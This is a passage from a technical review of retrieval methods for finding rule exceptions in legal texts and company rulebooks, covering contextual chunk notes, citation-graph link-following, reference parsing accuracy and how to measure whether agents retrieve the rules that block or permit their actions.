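The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, so it gives no estimate of how often retrieval systems fail these tests.

Retrieving the governing clauses as well would fix the Brazilian example but not the invented rulebook. The exception to clause 12 is in clause 31, which is not above it in the hierarchy, so a system that always added the headings above clause 12 would still miss the exception. De Martim recognises that exceptions and definitions can be in other articles, and argues that retrieval must then follow recorded relations between provisions, as some graph-based systems do.

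### The right clause from the wrong document

A company with several buildings may have a nearly identical rulebook for each, and an agent that applies another building's exceptions can do as much harm as one that finds none. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured this kind of error on contracts and privacy policies. Their measure, document-level retrieval mismatch, is

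$$\text{DRM@}k = \frac{\text{chunks among the first } k \text{ that come from a wrong document}}{k}.$$

The mismatch rate exceeded 95% for non-disclosure agreements in a collection of 362 documents. These agreements share most of their wording and differ mainly in names, dates and a few terms. Some mismatch is unavoidable when k, the number of chunks retrieved, is large. The largest k tested was 64, and an agreement with 20 chunks cannot fill that many places.

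Reuter and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and put it in front of every chunk from that document before indexing. This roughly halved the mismatch rate and improved the precision and recall of the retrieved text. Longer summaries were no better. With chunks of 500 characters, doubling the summary to 300 characters lowered recall from 42% to 38%. They also worked with two legal experts to write instructions telling the model to pick out the terms that distinguish one agreement from another, but these generally didn't help either.

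A search can find the right document and still miss part of the exception. One question asked whether an agreement with the company Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop information similar to the confidential material. The answer combines an opening clause, under which the recipient's obligations "shall not apply" to certain information, with item (d), which covers information the recipient developed independently. Adding summaries changed the top result from the title of another company's agreement to item (d) alone. Reuter and colleagues describe this as successful retrieval of the document, with 50% recall of the text. But the missing half contains the words "shall not apply", and without them item (d) could equally belong to a list of things the recipient must keep secret.

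Document summaries offer little to an agent with one rulebook, because every chunk would get the same summary, which would not distinguish clause 31 from its neighbours.

### Adding context to each chunk

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, published in 2024, recommends putting the whole collection in the prompt, without retrieval, when it is under 200,000 tokens. The invented rulebook would fit easily. The model could still overlook an exception, but every exception would be in the prompt.

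For larger collections, Anthropic proposes adding a note to each chunk. A language model receives the whole document and one chunk, and writes 50 to 100 tokens placing the chunk in context. Software puts the note in front of the chunk before computing the embedding and building the BM25 index. A good note for clause 31 would be "Exempts the labs in Schedule B from the duty to release door locks during a fire alarm." The indexed text would then include the subject missing from the clause.

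Anthropic tested the method on computer code, fiction and scientific papers, and counted how many relevant chunks failed to reach the top 20.

| Method | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Embeddings without notes | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with notes | 3.7% |
| Embeddings and BM25, both with notes | 2.9% |
| The same, followed by a reranker | 1.9% |

Only the first step isolates the effect of the notes, since the others also add a second search or a reranker. Anthropic had also tried general document summaries but, unlike Reuter and colleagues, saw "very limited gains". Much of the difference is probably due to the document collections they used, because a summary helps most when many documents are nearly identical.

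Prior and colleagues found that, on the German Civil Code, chunks with notes had significantly lower recall than plain sections. The model that wrote the notes was given the headings above each chunk and the rest of its section, but not the other sections that the chunk referred to. For clause 31, such a model could have written only that the clause exempts some premises from another clause.

*Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) takes a more mechanical approach to a UN vehicle-safety regulation, using fixed patterns to detect references and adding the paragraphs and tables they point to. With this method, clause 31's chunk would gain the text of clause 12 and Schedule B, so it would contain all eight content words of the lock query and probably rank above clause 12. But the software has to recognise every form of reference, and the chunks grow quickly when a clause refers to many others. Whichever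 method developers use, amending clause 12 makes the added text in clause 31's chunk out of date.

*Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr et al., 2024) introduces a method that adds context to the embeddings without changing the text. The encoder first reads the whole document and produces a vector for each token that can reflect the surrounding text. The software then divides the document into chunks and averages the vectors within each, as in ordinary pooling.

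*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (Conti, Faysse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with the sentence "He became emperor in 1804", which a search for Napoleon would otherwise have trouble finding. Similarly, the vectors for "Clause 12" inside clause 31 could carry some information about fire alarms. But the method doesn't ensure this, since the encoder would have to learn that the number refers to a particular earlier clause. The paper's encoder also reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so in a longer rulebook it may never process a rule and its exception together.

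### CRAwLeR: questions that depend on a cross-reference

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested whether notes help a retriever find passages that make sense only through a reference to another passage. Their bachelor's thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, *CRAwLeR* (Cross-Reference Aware Legal Retrieval), uses seven Danish and seven Polish legal documents, each at least 32,000 tokens long.

Each item consists of a question and a target chunk that contains the answer but refers to another chunk for part of its meaning. In one Danish example, the target provides that the state pays for the consulting function in section 163. The question is whether the state pays for free advice to children with reduced physical or mental functioning and their families. Only section 163 shows that this advice is the consulting function. A retriever succeeds if it ranks the target high, even if it does not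 find section 163.

Software first identified chunks that referred to other chunks, 4,299 in the Polish laws and 3,111 in the Danish ones. The questions then had to pass several steps:

1. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, wrote a question for each chunk, using the target, the referenced text and its surroundings.
2. Jalocha and Michelsen removed failed outputs and, in Polish, targets that were only fragments of a list.
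3. They removed every question for which BM25 or BGE-M3, a dense retriever, already ranked the target near the top, above tenth place.
4. The same language model checked that the question was about the target and required the referenced text.

Only 300 Polish and 158 Danish questions remained, 7% and 5% of the candidates. Jalocha and Michelsen read 28 from each set and judged 22 of the Polish and 24 of the Danish questions valid, about 80% overall. A question was valid if it concerned the target and could not be matched to it without context. Most of the invalid ones were about something the target did not contain. Neither author has legal training, so a lawyer might have judged some questions differently.

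For the main test, Qwen3-235B wrote a note for every chunk, using the whole law as context. With these notes, BGE-M3 ranked the target in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones, while BM25 did so for 39% and 47%. Because of the third filtering step, both retrievers would have scored close to zero without notes, so the size of the gain does not show how much notes would help with ordinary questions.

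#### Why the notes fail

Jalocha and Michelsen attribute the remaining errors mainly to the model that writes the notes. They repeated the test with a smaller note-writer, Qwen3-30B, and a small version of multilingual E5, which they expected to be a weaker retriever. The table gives recall@10 in percent.

| Note-writer | Retriever | Polish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | E5 small | 42.0 | 41.1 |
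| Qwen3-30B | BGE-M3 | 41.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | E5 small | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | BGE-M3 | 58.7 | 55.1 |

The larger note-writer added 14 to 17 percentage points, while the choice of retriever made almost no difference. The retriever comparison is somewhat unfair to BGE-M3, because the filter had removed the questions that BGE-M3 could answer without notes but not those that E5 could answer without them. Jalocha and Michelsen add that the two retrievers may be about equally good in Danish and Polish. The note-writer's effect does not depend on either point, and it suggests that current models, which are much stronger than Qwen3-235B, would write more useful notes.

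The notes support this diagnosis. Among the valid questions in the hand-checked samples, both retrievers missed four in Polish and eight in Danish. All four Polish notes either paraphrased the chunk or added nothing useful. Three of the Danish notes described the wrong topic, and five were too vague.

One of the vague notes left out the exception that the question was about. Under the rule in the chunk, the municipal board allocates vacant homes for elderly people "except per § 55". The note correctly described the waiting list and the order of priority but did not mention section 55 or what it covers. The instructions called only for a short context that would improve search. A developer could instead ask for every exception and the substance of every reference, but Jalocha and Michelsen did not test this. They did try showing the note-writer overlapping parts of a law instead of the whole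 law, which made no clear difference on 29 questions.

The referenced chunks also often outranked the target. With BGE-M3, at least one ranked higher for 17 of the 22 valid Polish questions and 16 of the 24 valid Danish ones. With BM25, the figures were 15 and 21. This is understandable because the questions take much of their content from the referenced text. If the target were the exception in clause 31 and the referenced text were the general rule in clause 12, the rule would tend to rank above the exception, even after a model had written notes for both. The order does no harm if both reach the agent, but a system that keeps only a few chunks may drop the exception.

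#### How much of this concerns exceptions

Exceptions are only one kind of cross-reference in CRAwLeR. Some closely resemble clause 31. Under the target in one example from the question-writing instructions, an earlier provision "does not apply" to certain employees posted abroad. But Jalocha and Michelsen give no separate score for exceptions. They also report that the question-writing model often misunderstood references that introduced an exception to the rule in the same chunk, and wrote flawed questions about them. The filters may therefore have removed many such cases.

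The benchmark also leaves out two kinds of dependence found in the invented rulebook. Schedule B refers to no other clause and matters only because clause 31 refers to it. CRAwLeR has no targets whose meaning comes from a chunk that refers to them. Clause 47 also leads to clause 31 and from there to clause 12, whereas CRAwLeR's questions follow references for only one step. Jalocha and Michelsen tried longer chains, but the question-writing model rarely used them.

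## Retrieval that follows the links between clauses

Clause 31 shares almost nothing with the lock query, but it names clause 12, which matches the query well. A program can follow that reference from one clause to the other without comparing their texts. The similarity search then only has to find one of the relevant clauses, and the program can follow references to the rest.

### The algorithm on the invented rulebook

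Most systems of this kind work in four steps:

1. Before any query arrives, a parser finds the references in the rulebook and stores each one as an edge, a link from the clause that contains the reference to the clause it names. An edge can have a type, such as "disapplies" or "defines".
2. When a query arrives, an ordinary search returns a few clauses, the seeds.
3. The program adds every clause that shares an edge with a seed, then every clause that shares an edge with one of those, and so on. Each round is one hop.
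4. The program stops at a hop limit, or earlier if a round adds nothing new.

The invented rulebook has three edges, each running from the citing clause to the text it cites. Clause 31 disapplies clause 12, clause 31 takes its list of premises from Schedule B, and clause 47 overrides clause 31. If the first search returns clause 12 and Schedule B, a program that only follows edges forward adds nothing, because neither result cites anything. A program that also follows edges backward finds clause 31 on the first hop and clause 47 on the second.

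Let $S_h$ be the set of clauses after $h$ hops, and let $(u,v)$ be in $E$ when clause $u$ cites clause $v$. Then

$$S_{h+1} = S_h \cup \{\,v : (u,v) \in E \ \text{ or } \ (v,u) \in E \ \text{ for some } u \in S_h\,\}.$$

A system that follows links only forward leaves out the condition $(v,u) \in E$. Following them backward needs no extra parsing, because the program can store each edge under both of the clauses it connects.

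Some systems follow citations only forward, from the citing clause to the cited one. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system that searches the 725 articles of the Japanese Civil Code. When BM25 returns an article that cites another, the system adds the cited article, typically expanding ten candidates to between 11 and 17. This would work for a rule that begins "Subject to clause 31", but if the search returned only clause 12, it would not find a separate clause saying that clause 12 does not apply.

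The hop limit matters too, because a chain of exceptions can reverse the answer at every step. With clause 12 and Schedule B as seeds, the results are:

| Hop limit | Clauses added | Lab 2.14 is empty | Someone is known to be inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Release (wrong) | Release (right) |
| 1 | Clause 31 | Keep locked (right) | Keep locked (wrong) |
| 2 | Clauses 31 and 47 | Keep locked (right) | Release (right) |

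With a limit of one hop, the assistant retrieves the exception but not its counter-exception, and leaves a person locked in during a fire. A developer can avoid this by exempting defeaters from the limit and following them until no new ones appear. The search still ends, because the program never adds the same clause twice.

Following links in both directions also helps with the statute on vacant federal offices, where subsection (a)(3) and the bar on nominees in (b)(1) aren't directly linked. Both provisions refer to (a)(1), so a program that started from (a)(3) could follow its reference to (a)(1) and then find the bar among the provisions that refer to (a)(1).

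### Citation links in Korean fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of link-following on safety rules. In South Korean fire-safety law, an act sets out general duties and leaves the details to decrees, rules and technical standards. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", which would mean it needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. The definition of a windowless storey matches the question well, but it leaves the method of measuring floor area to a decree under the Building Act, and that decree contains the answer.

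Chae and colleagues divided 131 statutes and regulations into 4,467 provisions. They took most of the links between provisions from hyperlinks on the government's legal website, and wrote a pattern-matching parser for references such as "the preceding Article", which often had no hyperlink. Their benchmark, SearchFireSafety, tests both retrieval and how models answer without a linked provision they need. The retrieval experiment uses 876 real questions sent to the National Fire Agency, whose officers cited the relevant provisions in their replies, an average of 1.5 per question.

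The system takes the 15 provisions most similar to the query as seeds and gives a bonus to the provisions they cite. For a provision $n$, the bonus is

$$B(n) = \frac{1}{L(n)} \sum_{s \,\to\, n} \frac{S(s)}{L(s)}, \qquad L(x) = \log(\deg(x) + 1),$$

where the sum covers the seeds $s$ that link to $n$, and $S$ is similarity to the query. For a seed, $\deg$ counts the links going out, and for $n$ it counts the links coming in. Dividing by $L$ lowers the bonus when the seed cites many provisions or when many provisions cite $n$, as they often do the first article of a law. The final score is

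$$S'(n) = S(n) + \beta\, B(n)\,(1 - S(n)),$$

with $\beta = 0.3$. The last factor gives the largest increases to provisions with low similarity.

| Embedding model | Ranking | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | Similarity | 48.70 | 57.72 | 69.02 |
| | With links | 53.26 | 62.32 | 73.49 |
| BGE-M3 | Similarity | 53.77 | 61.66 | 72.79 |
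| | With links | 54.70 | 62.86 | 74.57 |

The gain in recall@10 is equivalent to finding everything relevant for about 40 more of the 876 questions with the Qwen model, and about eight more with BGE-M3. Chae and colleagues compared several values of $\beta$ on these same questions. With BGE-M3, recall@10 fell slightly below the similarity baseline at 0.5 and continued to fall at higher values, so part of BGE-M3's small gain may come from choosing a favourable setting. Training BGE-M3 on fire-safety questions helped more than the links did, raising recall@10 to 57.25. Adding the links then brought it to 58.37.

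Citation links contain information that similarity lacks. For comparison, Chae and colleagues moved the query towards the average of its top results, a standard way to widen a search. This raised the Qwen model's recall@10 by less than half a point and lowered BGE-M3's by more than one. They also built a second graph that linked each provision to those with the most similar embeddings. The 1-hop hit rate, which indicates how often a link leads directly from a retrieved provision to a needed one, was 0.041 for these similarity links and 0.156 for citation links, so most citation links still didn't lead to a needed provision.

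These results are little evidence of how well the method finds exceptions, because only 9.4% of the questions concern installation requirements and exemptions, and the recall figures combine all types of question. The bonus also goes only from a provision to the ones it cites. This helps when an act delegates details to a decree, but for clause 31 the bonus would have to go in the opposite direction.

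Even with backward links, the bonus might be too small to rank an exception above irrelevant clauses. Suppose we use the two-coordinate similarities from the start, with clause 12 as the only linked seed. Clause 12 has one link and clause 31 has three, so with natural logarithms the bonus for clause 31 is $0.997 / (\log 2 \cdot \log 4) \approx 1.04$. Its score rises from 0.47 to about 0.64, while the irrelevant clause on testing fire doors scores 0.98. At $\beta = 0.9$, the highest value in the experiment, clause 31 would reach 0.965 and still rank below the fire door clause. For exceptions, adding the linked clauses directly to the results is safer than raising their scores.

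### A graph that links each proviso to its rule

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act and adds linked clauses directly. A parser splits the Act wherever the statute's markers show a new section, subsection or proviso. It stores three types of edge: from a unit to its parent, between a rule and its proviso, and from one section to another that it cites.

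The software stores each proviso as its own chunk and links it to its rule in the same operation, so neither the chunk nor the link can exist without the other. Fixed-length chunking, by contrast, can cut a proviso off from its rule. A search can find the proviso directly or, if the proviso does not match the query, by following the link from its rule. One language model plans the search and is instructed to follow proviso links whenever the question concerns a duty or a right. A second generates the employer's arguments and checks the retrieved text for exceptions that would defeat the worker's claim.

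The planner allows one hop for simple factual questions, two for questions about conditions and three for questions that combine several provisions. The one-hop limit could be too low for a query that only looks simple, such as "Should I release the door lock?" One hop from clause 12 would reach clause 31 but not clause 47.

Faria and colleagues tested four ways of searching on 500 questions they had written about the Act.

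| Search | Precision of the first retrieval |
|---|---|
| Dense | 0.52 |
| Dense and BM25 | 0.69 |
| Dense with link-following | 0.74 |
| Complete system | 0.78 |

Precision is the share of the retrieved text that is relevant, so it can be high even when the search has missed an exception. A more informative measure here is how much of each reference answer the retrieved text supports, as estimated by GPT-4.1. The complete system averaged 0.913 on this measure, compared with 0.844 without link-following. Link-following clearly helps this system, but the complete system is barely ahead of a much simpler baseline that used HyDE, which searches with an invented answer, and scored 0.905.

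Questions about exceptions have no separate score. The nearest category, "conditional reasoning", contains 74 questions about rules that depend on a condition or a proviso. In this category, the system's own auditor found no missing link in 98.8% of its checks, the highest rate of the seven categories. But the auditor relies partly on a small language model, GPT-4o mini. The published questions also do not list the provisions that each answer needs, so nobody can use them to count how many provisos the search missed.

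In one worked example, which resembles clause 31, section 15 of the Act exempts small establishments from sections 12 to 18. The system found the exemption and answered correctly. But the parser links cross-references only within a chapter, so an exemption in a different chapter would have no link to its rule. The planner's instructions also describe following cross-references forward, from the main section to another it refers to.

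### Adding relations to the query

A system can also use a graph to change the query instead of the results. In *CA-RAG*, Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) used language models to draft data-sharing agreements for healthcare, education and finance, one section at a time. For each section, their system picks up to three concepts from a list of what such agreements contain and up to three relations, such as "Recipient Agency PROHIBITS Onward Sharing Without Legal Basis", from a graph of policies. It adds these to the query and then runs an ordinary dense search.

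People judged whether each passage in the combined top 20 results of the old and new methods was relevant. Pooled recall is the share of the passages judged relevant that a method returns in its first k results.

| k | Precision, ordinary search | Precision, CA-RAG | Pooled recall, ordinary search | Pooled recall, CA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.257 | 0.275 |
| 6 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.540 | 0.595 |
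| 9 | 0.550 | 0.587 | 0.865 | 0.919 |

Pooled recall overstates true recall because it ignores relevant passages that neither method found. The gains were consistent but modest, and they did not extend to every kind of evidence. Kumar and colleagues also checked how many of an agreement's mandatory clauses had direct support in the retrieved passages. Compared with ordinary search, CA-RAG found direct support for more of these clauses in healthcare but fewer in finance, which had the largest graph. They conclude that meeting the graph's requirements does not guarantee evidence for every mandatory clause.

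The method's more basic weakness with exceptions is that it chooses relations by their similarity to the heading of the section it is writing. A relation taken from clause 31, such as "clause 31 disapplies clause 12", would be no more similar to the lock query than clause 31 itself is, so the system would probably leave it out. The query would then never mention the exception.

### Exceptions that have no link

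Link-following retrieval can only use recorded links. A parser can't record a link for an unstated exception, or for a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which names no specific provision. Some references also lead outside the collection. Jalocha and Michelsen note that a fraction of the references in their Danish and Polish laws point to other documents.

Scope sections cause a similar difficulty. In the US lockout standard, only the document's hierarchy connects the duty in paragraph (c)(1) with the note on minor adjustments in (a)(2)(ii). From (c)(1), a program would have to go up to (c) and the whole section, then down through (a), (a)(2) and (a)(2)(ii) to the note. This would take six hops, and the program would collect all the other paragraphs of the standard on the way. A better solution is to identify scope paragraphs when building the graph and link each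 one directly to everything it limits.

Hierarchy can still help with ranking. According to *TUSI* (2026), a benchmark for Persian law, earlier researchers built a graph from the headings of the Belgian legal codes and found that it improved the retrieval of articles. Another system, for 203 internal resolutions of an energy company, collects evidence along the path from the top of a document down to a single item. Such a path would include the words that introduce a list, but not a scope paragraph on a different branch.

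Experts can record the links that drafters left out. For *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), legal experts spent seven months on a graph of the Chinese Civil Code. They wrote 409 cards, each stating one legal rule with its conditions, effects and exceptions, and the graph connects the cards to 1,211 of the Code's 1,260 articles. It can also show relations that the articles do not state, such as that between the general rule in article 465, on who is bound by a contract, and the special rule in article 832, on the liability of carriers.

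For each query, the LEGO system first finds the eight most similar cards. It then selects articles one at a time. An article $a$ scores

$$\Delta(a \mid S) = d(a) + \lambda_1\, g(a) + \lambda_2\, n(a,S) - \lambda_3\, o(a,S),$$

where $S$ is the set of articles selected so far, $d$ is the article's similarity to the query and $g$ is the strength of its link to the chosen cards. The term $n$ counts the chosen cards that the article would cover for the first time, and $o$ counts those that $S$ already covers. An article that adds a new legal issue can therefore beat one that repeats the main rule, which should favour exceptions.

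The benefit was small. On 723 questions from the Chinese bar examination, the graph raised recall@8 to 72.5%, from 68.4% with a plain dense search of the same articles. The much larger rise that Chen and colleagues emphasise, from 28.0%, is measured against a weaker baseline. A small model answered 30.3% of the questions correctly with the graph, up from 29.6%, a gain of five questions. Even with exactly the right articles, the model reached only 31.1%, so it was the main limit on the results. Chen and colleagues do not report recall for exceptions separately.

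A company rulebook is usually much shorter than a civil code, so a similar graph would take less work. A rulebook of 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs, few enough for a current language model to check each pair for conflicts. The model would make mistakes, so a person should decide which clause prevails before the link goes into the graph.

### Heavily cited clauses

The more links a program follows, the more irrelevant text it collects. If every clause has links to five others, ten seeds can bring in 50 clauses on the first hop and 200 more on the second, which is nearly all of a 300-clause rulebook. Some clauses also have far more links than others. Every clause about doors may link to the clause that defines "door lock", and a program that reaches that definition and follows the links backward will add them all.

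*TheoremGraph* (2026) reports the same trade-off in mathematics, where the links are citations between theorems. Following links improved recall by 5.5 percentage points but increased the number of candidates from about 60 to about 115. It helped most for theorems with few links. The paper recommends reranking the larger set, but for rules this could undo the benefit, because a reranker that reads one clause at a time ignores the link that brought in clause 31. Irrelevant text can also make the answers worse. Of the baselines in the experiment by Faria and colleagues, a general-purpose graph system retrieved the most text per question, and its answers suffered most from irrelevant passages.

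Penalties for heavily cited provisions, like the ones Chae and colleagues use, help keep link-following from retrieving too many clauses, but they can also lower the ranking of broad exceptions. Suppose 40 clauses begin "Subject to clause 5", and clause 5 suspends them all in an emergency. The factor $1/L(n)$ would give clause 5 about a fifth of the bonus given to an exception cited once, even though clause 5 may be the most important clause in the rulebook.

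Edge types offer a more selective method. The program can choose the direction according to the wording of the reference.

| Wording in clause A | Direction to follow |
|---|---|
| "Subject to clause B", "as defined in clause B", "listed in Schedule B" | From A to B |
| "Clause B does not apply", "notwithstanding clause B" | From B to A |

These directions lead from clause 12 to clause 31, and from there to Schedule B and clause 47. They also prevent the program from going from a definition to every clause that uses it. But they would fail on the vacancies statute. Subsection (a)(3) applies "notwithstanding" (a)(1), so the program would go only from (a)(1) to (a)(3), and a search that started from (a)(3) would miss the bar on nominees. For a small rulebook, following every link is probably better despite the extra text, because current models can read long prompts.

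### Errors in the links

A parser that misreads a reference can send the program to the wrong clause or to none. Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bundesrecht*, measured how often this happens with references to German federal law, such as "§ 2 Abs. 1 Nr. 1, Nr. 7, Abs. 2 UrhG", which names three targets. Their software first splits a reference into its parts and writes out each target in full. On 2,944 human-annotated references, it got each type of part, such as the paragraph or sentence number, exactly right in at least 99.7% of cases. The score for lettered items is less reliable, because only 29 letters occur in the data and most of the correct cases are references without a letter. Counting only actual letters, the F1 score was 83.6%.

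The software then looks up the text of each target. Darji and colleagues checked 433 targets by hand against the official statutes.

| Level of the reference | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Section | 98 of 98 | 100% |
| Paragraph | 104 of 104 | 100% |
| Number | 36 of 38 | 94.7% |
| Sentence | 75 of 90 | 83.3% |
| Letter | 94 of 101 | 93.1% |
| Sub-letter | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| All | 409 of 433 | 94.5% |

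Fifteen of the 24 errors arose because the software miscounted sentences when one contained a list. In seven more, the reference skipped a level and the software returned a broader provision than the one cited. This second kind of error is fairly harmless for a search that needs to find exceptions, since the broader provision still contains the cited text.

If each of the three links the invented rulebook needs had a 94.5% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, all three would be correct about 84% of the time. The actual rate may be higher, because the rulebook's references are to whole clauses and a schedule, and the software made no errors with whole sections in German law. Developers can avoid most lookup errors by linking to the whole clause, even when a reference is to a single sentence.

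The test leaves out several harder problems. It began with references that someone had already located, and it excluded references to provisions that have since been repealed or renumbered. An outdated clause number is dangerous in a rulebook because the lookup can succeed and return the wrong rule. Company policies also use looser wording, such as "the exemption for biosafety labs", which contains no number for a parser to find. The parser must also interpret the words around a number to determine the type of edge, because "subject to clause 31", "as defined in clause 31" and "clause 31 does not apply" all have the same target.

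### Losing a condition when text becomes a graph

The systems described so far mostly link passages of the original text. GraphRAG, as *TUSI* describes it, instead uses a language model to extract entities and relations from the documents and build a graph from them. Each relation is usually a triple of subject, relation and object. De Martim objects that the groups that software infers from such a graph may combine provisions that merely share a topic, or separate provisions that belong together in law.

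Triples can also omit conditions. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, warn that qualifications can be lost when governance text is reduced to triples. The lockout standard shows how. A model might turn its note on routine adjustments into the triple

(lockout standard, does not cover, minor adjustments during production).

This leaves out the condition about other protective measures, which is the most dangerous part of the note to lose. A graph that only points to passages avoids this problem because the model still reads the note itself.

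Gaikwad and colleagues keep the original passages of 3,653 policy documents, with the page and edition of each, and let an agent search them repeatedly. The agent checks whether the passages support each statement in its draft answer and searches again if they don't. On 360 questions, the first 15 passages contained 83.0% of the needed evidence on average, compared with 73.7% when the agent could not repeat its search. But this kind of check only detects missing support, so it would pass an answer based on clause 12 alone.

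## Whether agents find the rules that govern their actions

An agent can follow links, search repeatedly and check its draft answer, and still act on clause 12 alone. To learn how often this happens, a developer has to compare the rules the agent retrieved with the rules that governed each action. Recall over all rules can greatly overstate how often the agent finds the rules that govern its actions.

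Suppose a test of the building assistant contains 100 proposed actions. Together they have 200 governing rules, counting a rule once for every action it bears on. Twenty of the 200 are blocking rules, which forbid the action. The search finds 190 rules, but all ten that it misses are blocking rules:

$$\text{recall over all rules} = \frac{190}{200} = 95\%, \qquad \text{recall over blocking rules} = \frac{10}{20} = 50\%.$$

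The first number looks like a success, yet the assistant could go ahead with as many as ten forbidden actions.

Nguy therefore counts blocking misses separately. If $B_x$ is the set of rules that forbid action $x$ and $S_x$ is the set that the search returned, the number of blocking misses is

$$\sum_x |B_x \setminus S_x| ,$$

which is 10 in this example. How many blocking misses a good overall score can hide depends on how rare blocking rules are. If they make up a share $b$ of all governing rules and overall recall is $R$, recall over blocking rules can be as low as

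$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-R}{b}\right).$$

An agent with an overall recall of 95% could still miss half of the blocking rules if they make up a tenth of all rules, and all of them if they make up a twentieth. Exceptions usually apply to few cases, so a test drawn from ordinary work may include hardly any of those cases.

Besides counting blocking misses, the developer has to record how much text reaches the model and how many permitted actions go ahead, because a search that returns the whole rulebook has no blocking misses and an agent that refuses everything never does anything forbidden. The developer also has to count missed counter-exceptions separately, because missing a clause that restores a duty, such as clause 47, is not a blocking miss.

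### How often a search finds the designated rule

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, measured recall on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and must follow company policy. They stopped recorded conversations just before an action and searched for the rule that decided it. At each of these points, which they call states, the correct decision is to allow the action, verify something first, or refuse.

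The search covered short statements that the benchmark's designers had attached to the tasks, 122 for the airline and 51 for the shop, rather than a real policy document. Some are rules, such as "Agent should not offer compensation unless the user asks", and others are facts about one customer's booking.

The designated rule ranked first for only 7% of the 85 airline states. Longer lists of results helped, but not much.

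| Search | Airline, recall@5 | Airline, recall@10 | Retail, recall@5 | Retail, recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ready-made retrievers | 0.18–0.24 | up to 0.36 | 0.55–0.60 | up to 0.72 |
| Expanded query, combined search | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Combined search, then a cross-encoder | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Choosing a section, then a rule within it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

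One of the four ready-made retrievers was a cross-encoder that scored every statement in the collection. It did no better than the others, so the low recall can't be explained by an initial search discarding the rule. Choosing a section first lowered recall further, because the rule could no longer be found if the choice was wrong.

Part of the difference between the airline and the shop comes from the size of their collections. Five results are 10% of the shop's statements but only 4% of the airline's. When Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein used the same kind of query for both, the rule appeared about a tenth of the way down each list.

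The results by decision, for one dense retriever on the airline states, are more relevant to blocking rules.

| Correct decision | States | Recall@5 | Median rank of the rule, out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 24 | 0.00 | 40 |
| Verify | 43 | 0.05 | 48 |
| Refuse | 18 | 0.50 | 7 |

The overall figure of about 0.13 understates how well the search found blocking rules. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein suggest that prohibitions use more distinctive language. Even so, the search missed the designated rule for nine of the 18 refusals, and extending the list from five results to ten recovered none of them. The zero for permitted actions also matters, because an exception can permit what a general rule forbids, and an agent that misses the exception will turn down a legitimate request.

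Recall rose to as much as 0.58 for the airline and 0.78 for the shop when the query also included the designers' notes on the scenario. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein left these results out of their main comparison because the designers wrote the notes knowing the correct outcome, and no agent would have those notes. A test can therefore look easy just because the same person wrote the rules and the situations.

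### Decisions made with the wrong rule

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein tested whether recall this low leads to poor decisions when they are based on the retrieved text, and got an unexpected result. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose between allowing, verifying and refusing, given a short summary of the state that listed the request, the known facts, the type of action and the designated rule. On the 85 test states, they changed only the line with the rule. Their measure, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of the three decisions and averages the results, so that rare decisions count as much as common ones.

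| Text in the line for the rule | Macro-F1 | Difference from the designated rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated rule | 0.604 | | |
| Top search result (MiniLM) | 0.580 | −0.024 | −0.233 to +0.207 |
| Top search result (BGE) | 0.571 | −0.033 | −0.338 to +0.269 |
| Random other statement | 0.315 | −0.288 | −0.543 to −0.017 |
| No line at all | 0.206 | −0.398 | −0.647 to −0.096 |

The search returned the wrong text 93% of the time, but the score hardly fell. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein conclude that exact recall can underestimate how useful a search is, and that developers should also measure the decisions.

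The intervals are wide because the 85 states come from only 15 tasks, and states from the same task tend to be alike. The researchers computed each interval by repeatedly drawing 15 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference, so a few unusual tasks can change the difference a lot. They had decided in advance to count a loss of up to 0.05 as no worse. The interval for MiniLM extends to a loss of 0.233, more than half of what the model loses when it gets no rule at all. The experiment did not detect a loss, but there could still be a large one.

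One annotator then read the 79 retrieved texts that did not match the designated rule and judged 59 inapplicable, ten partly relevant and ten sufficient for the decision. All ten sufficient texts were from refusals. Counting these and the four exact matches, the model had a usable rule for 14 of the 18 refusals, compared with four by exact matching alone. But the annotator knew the correct decisions, which may have made the judgements generous, and the ten sufficient texts came from only two tasks.

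It is harder to explain why 59 inapplicable texts did so little harm. They resembled the customer's request much more than random statements did, and many were facts about a booking. Perhaps the model could still decide from the rest of the summary when it saw one of these texts, while a random rule misled it. The retrieved texts were also about twice as long as the random ones, which may have helped. The score without any line was very low partly because the model had always seen a rule there during training.

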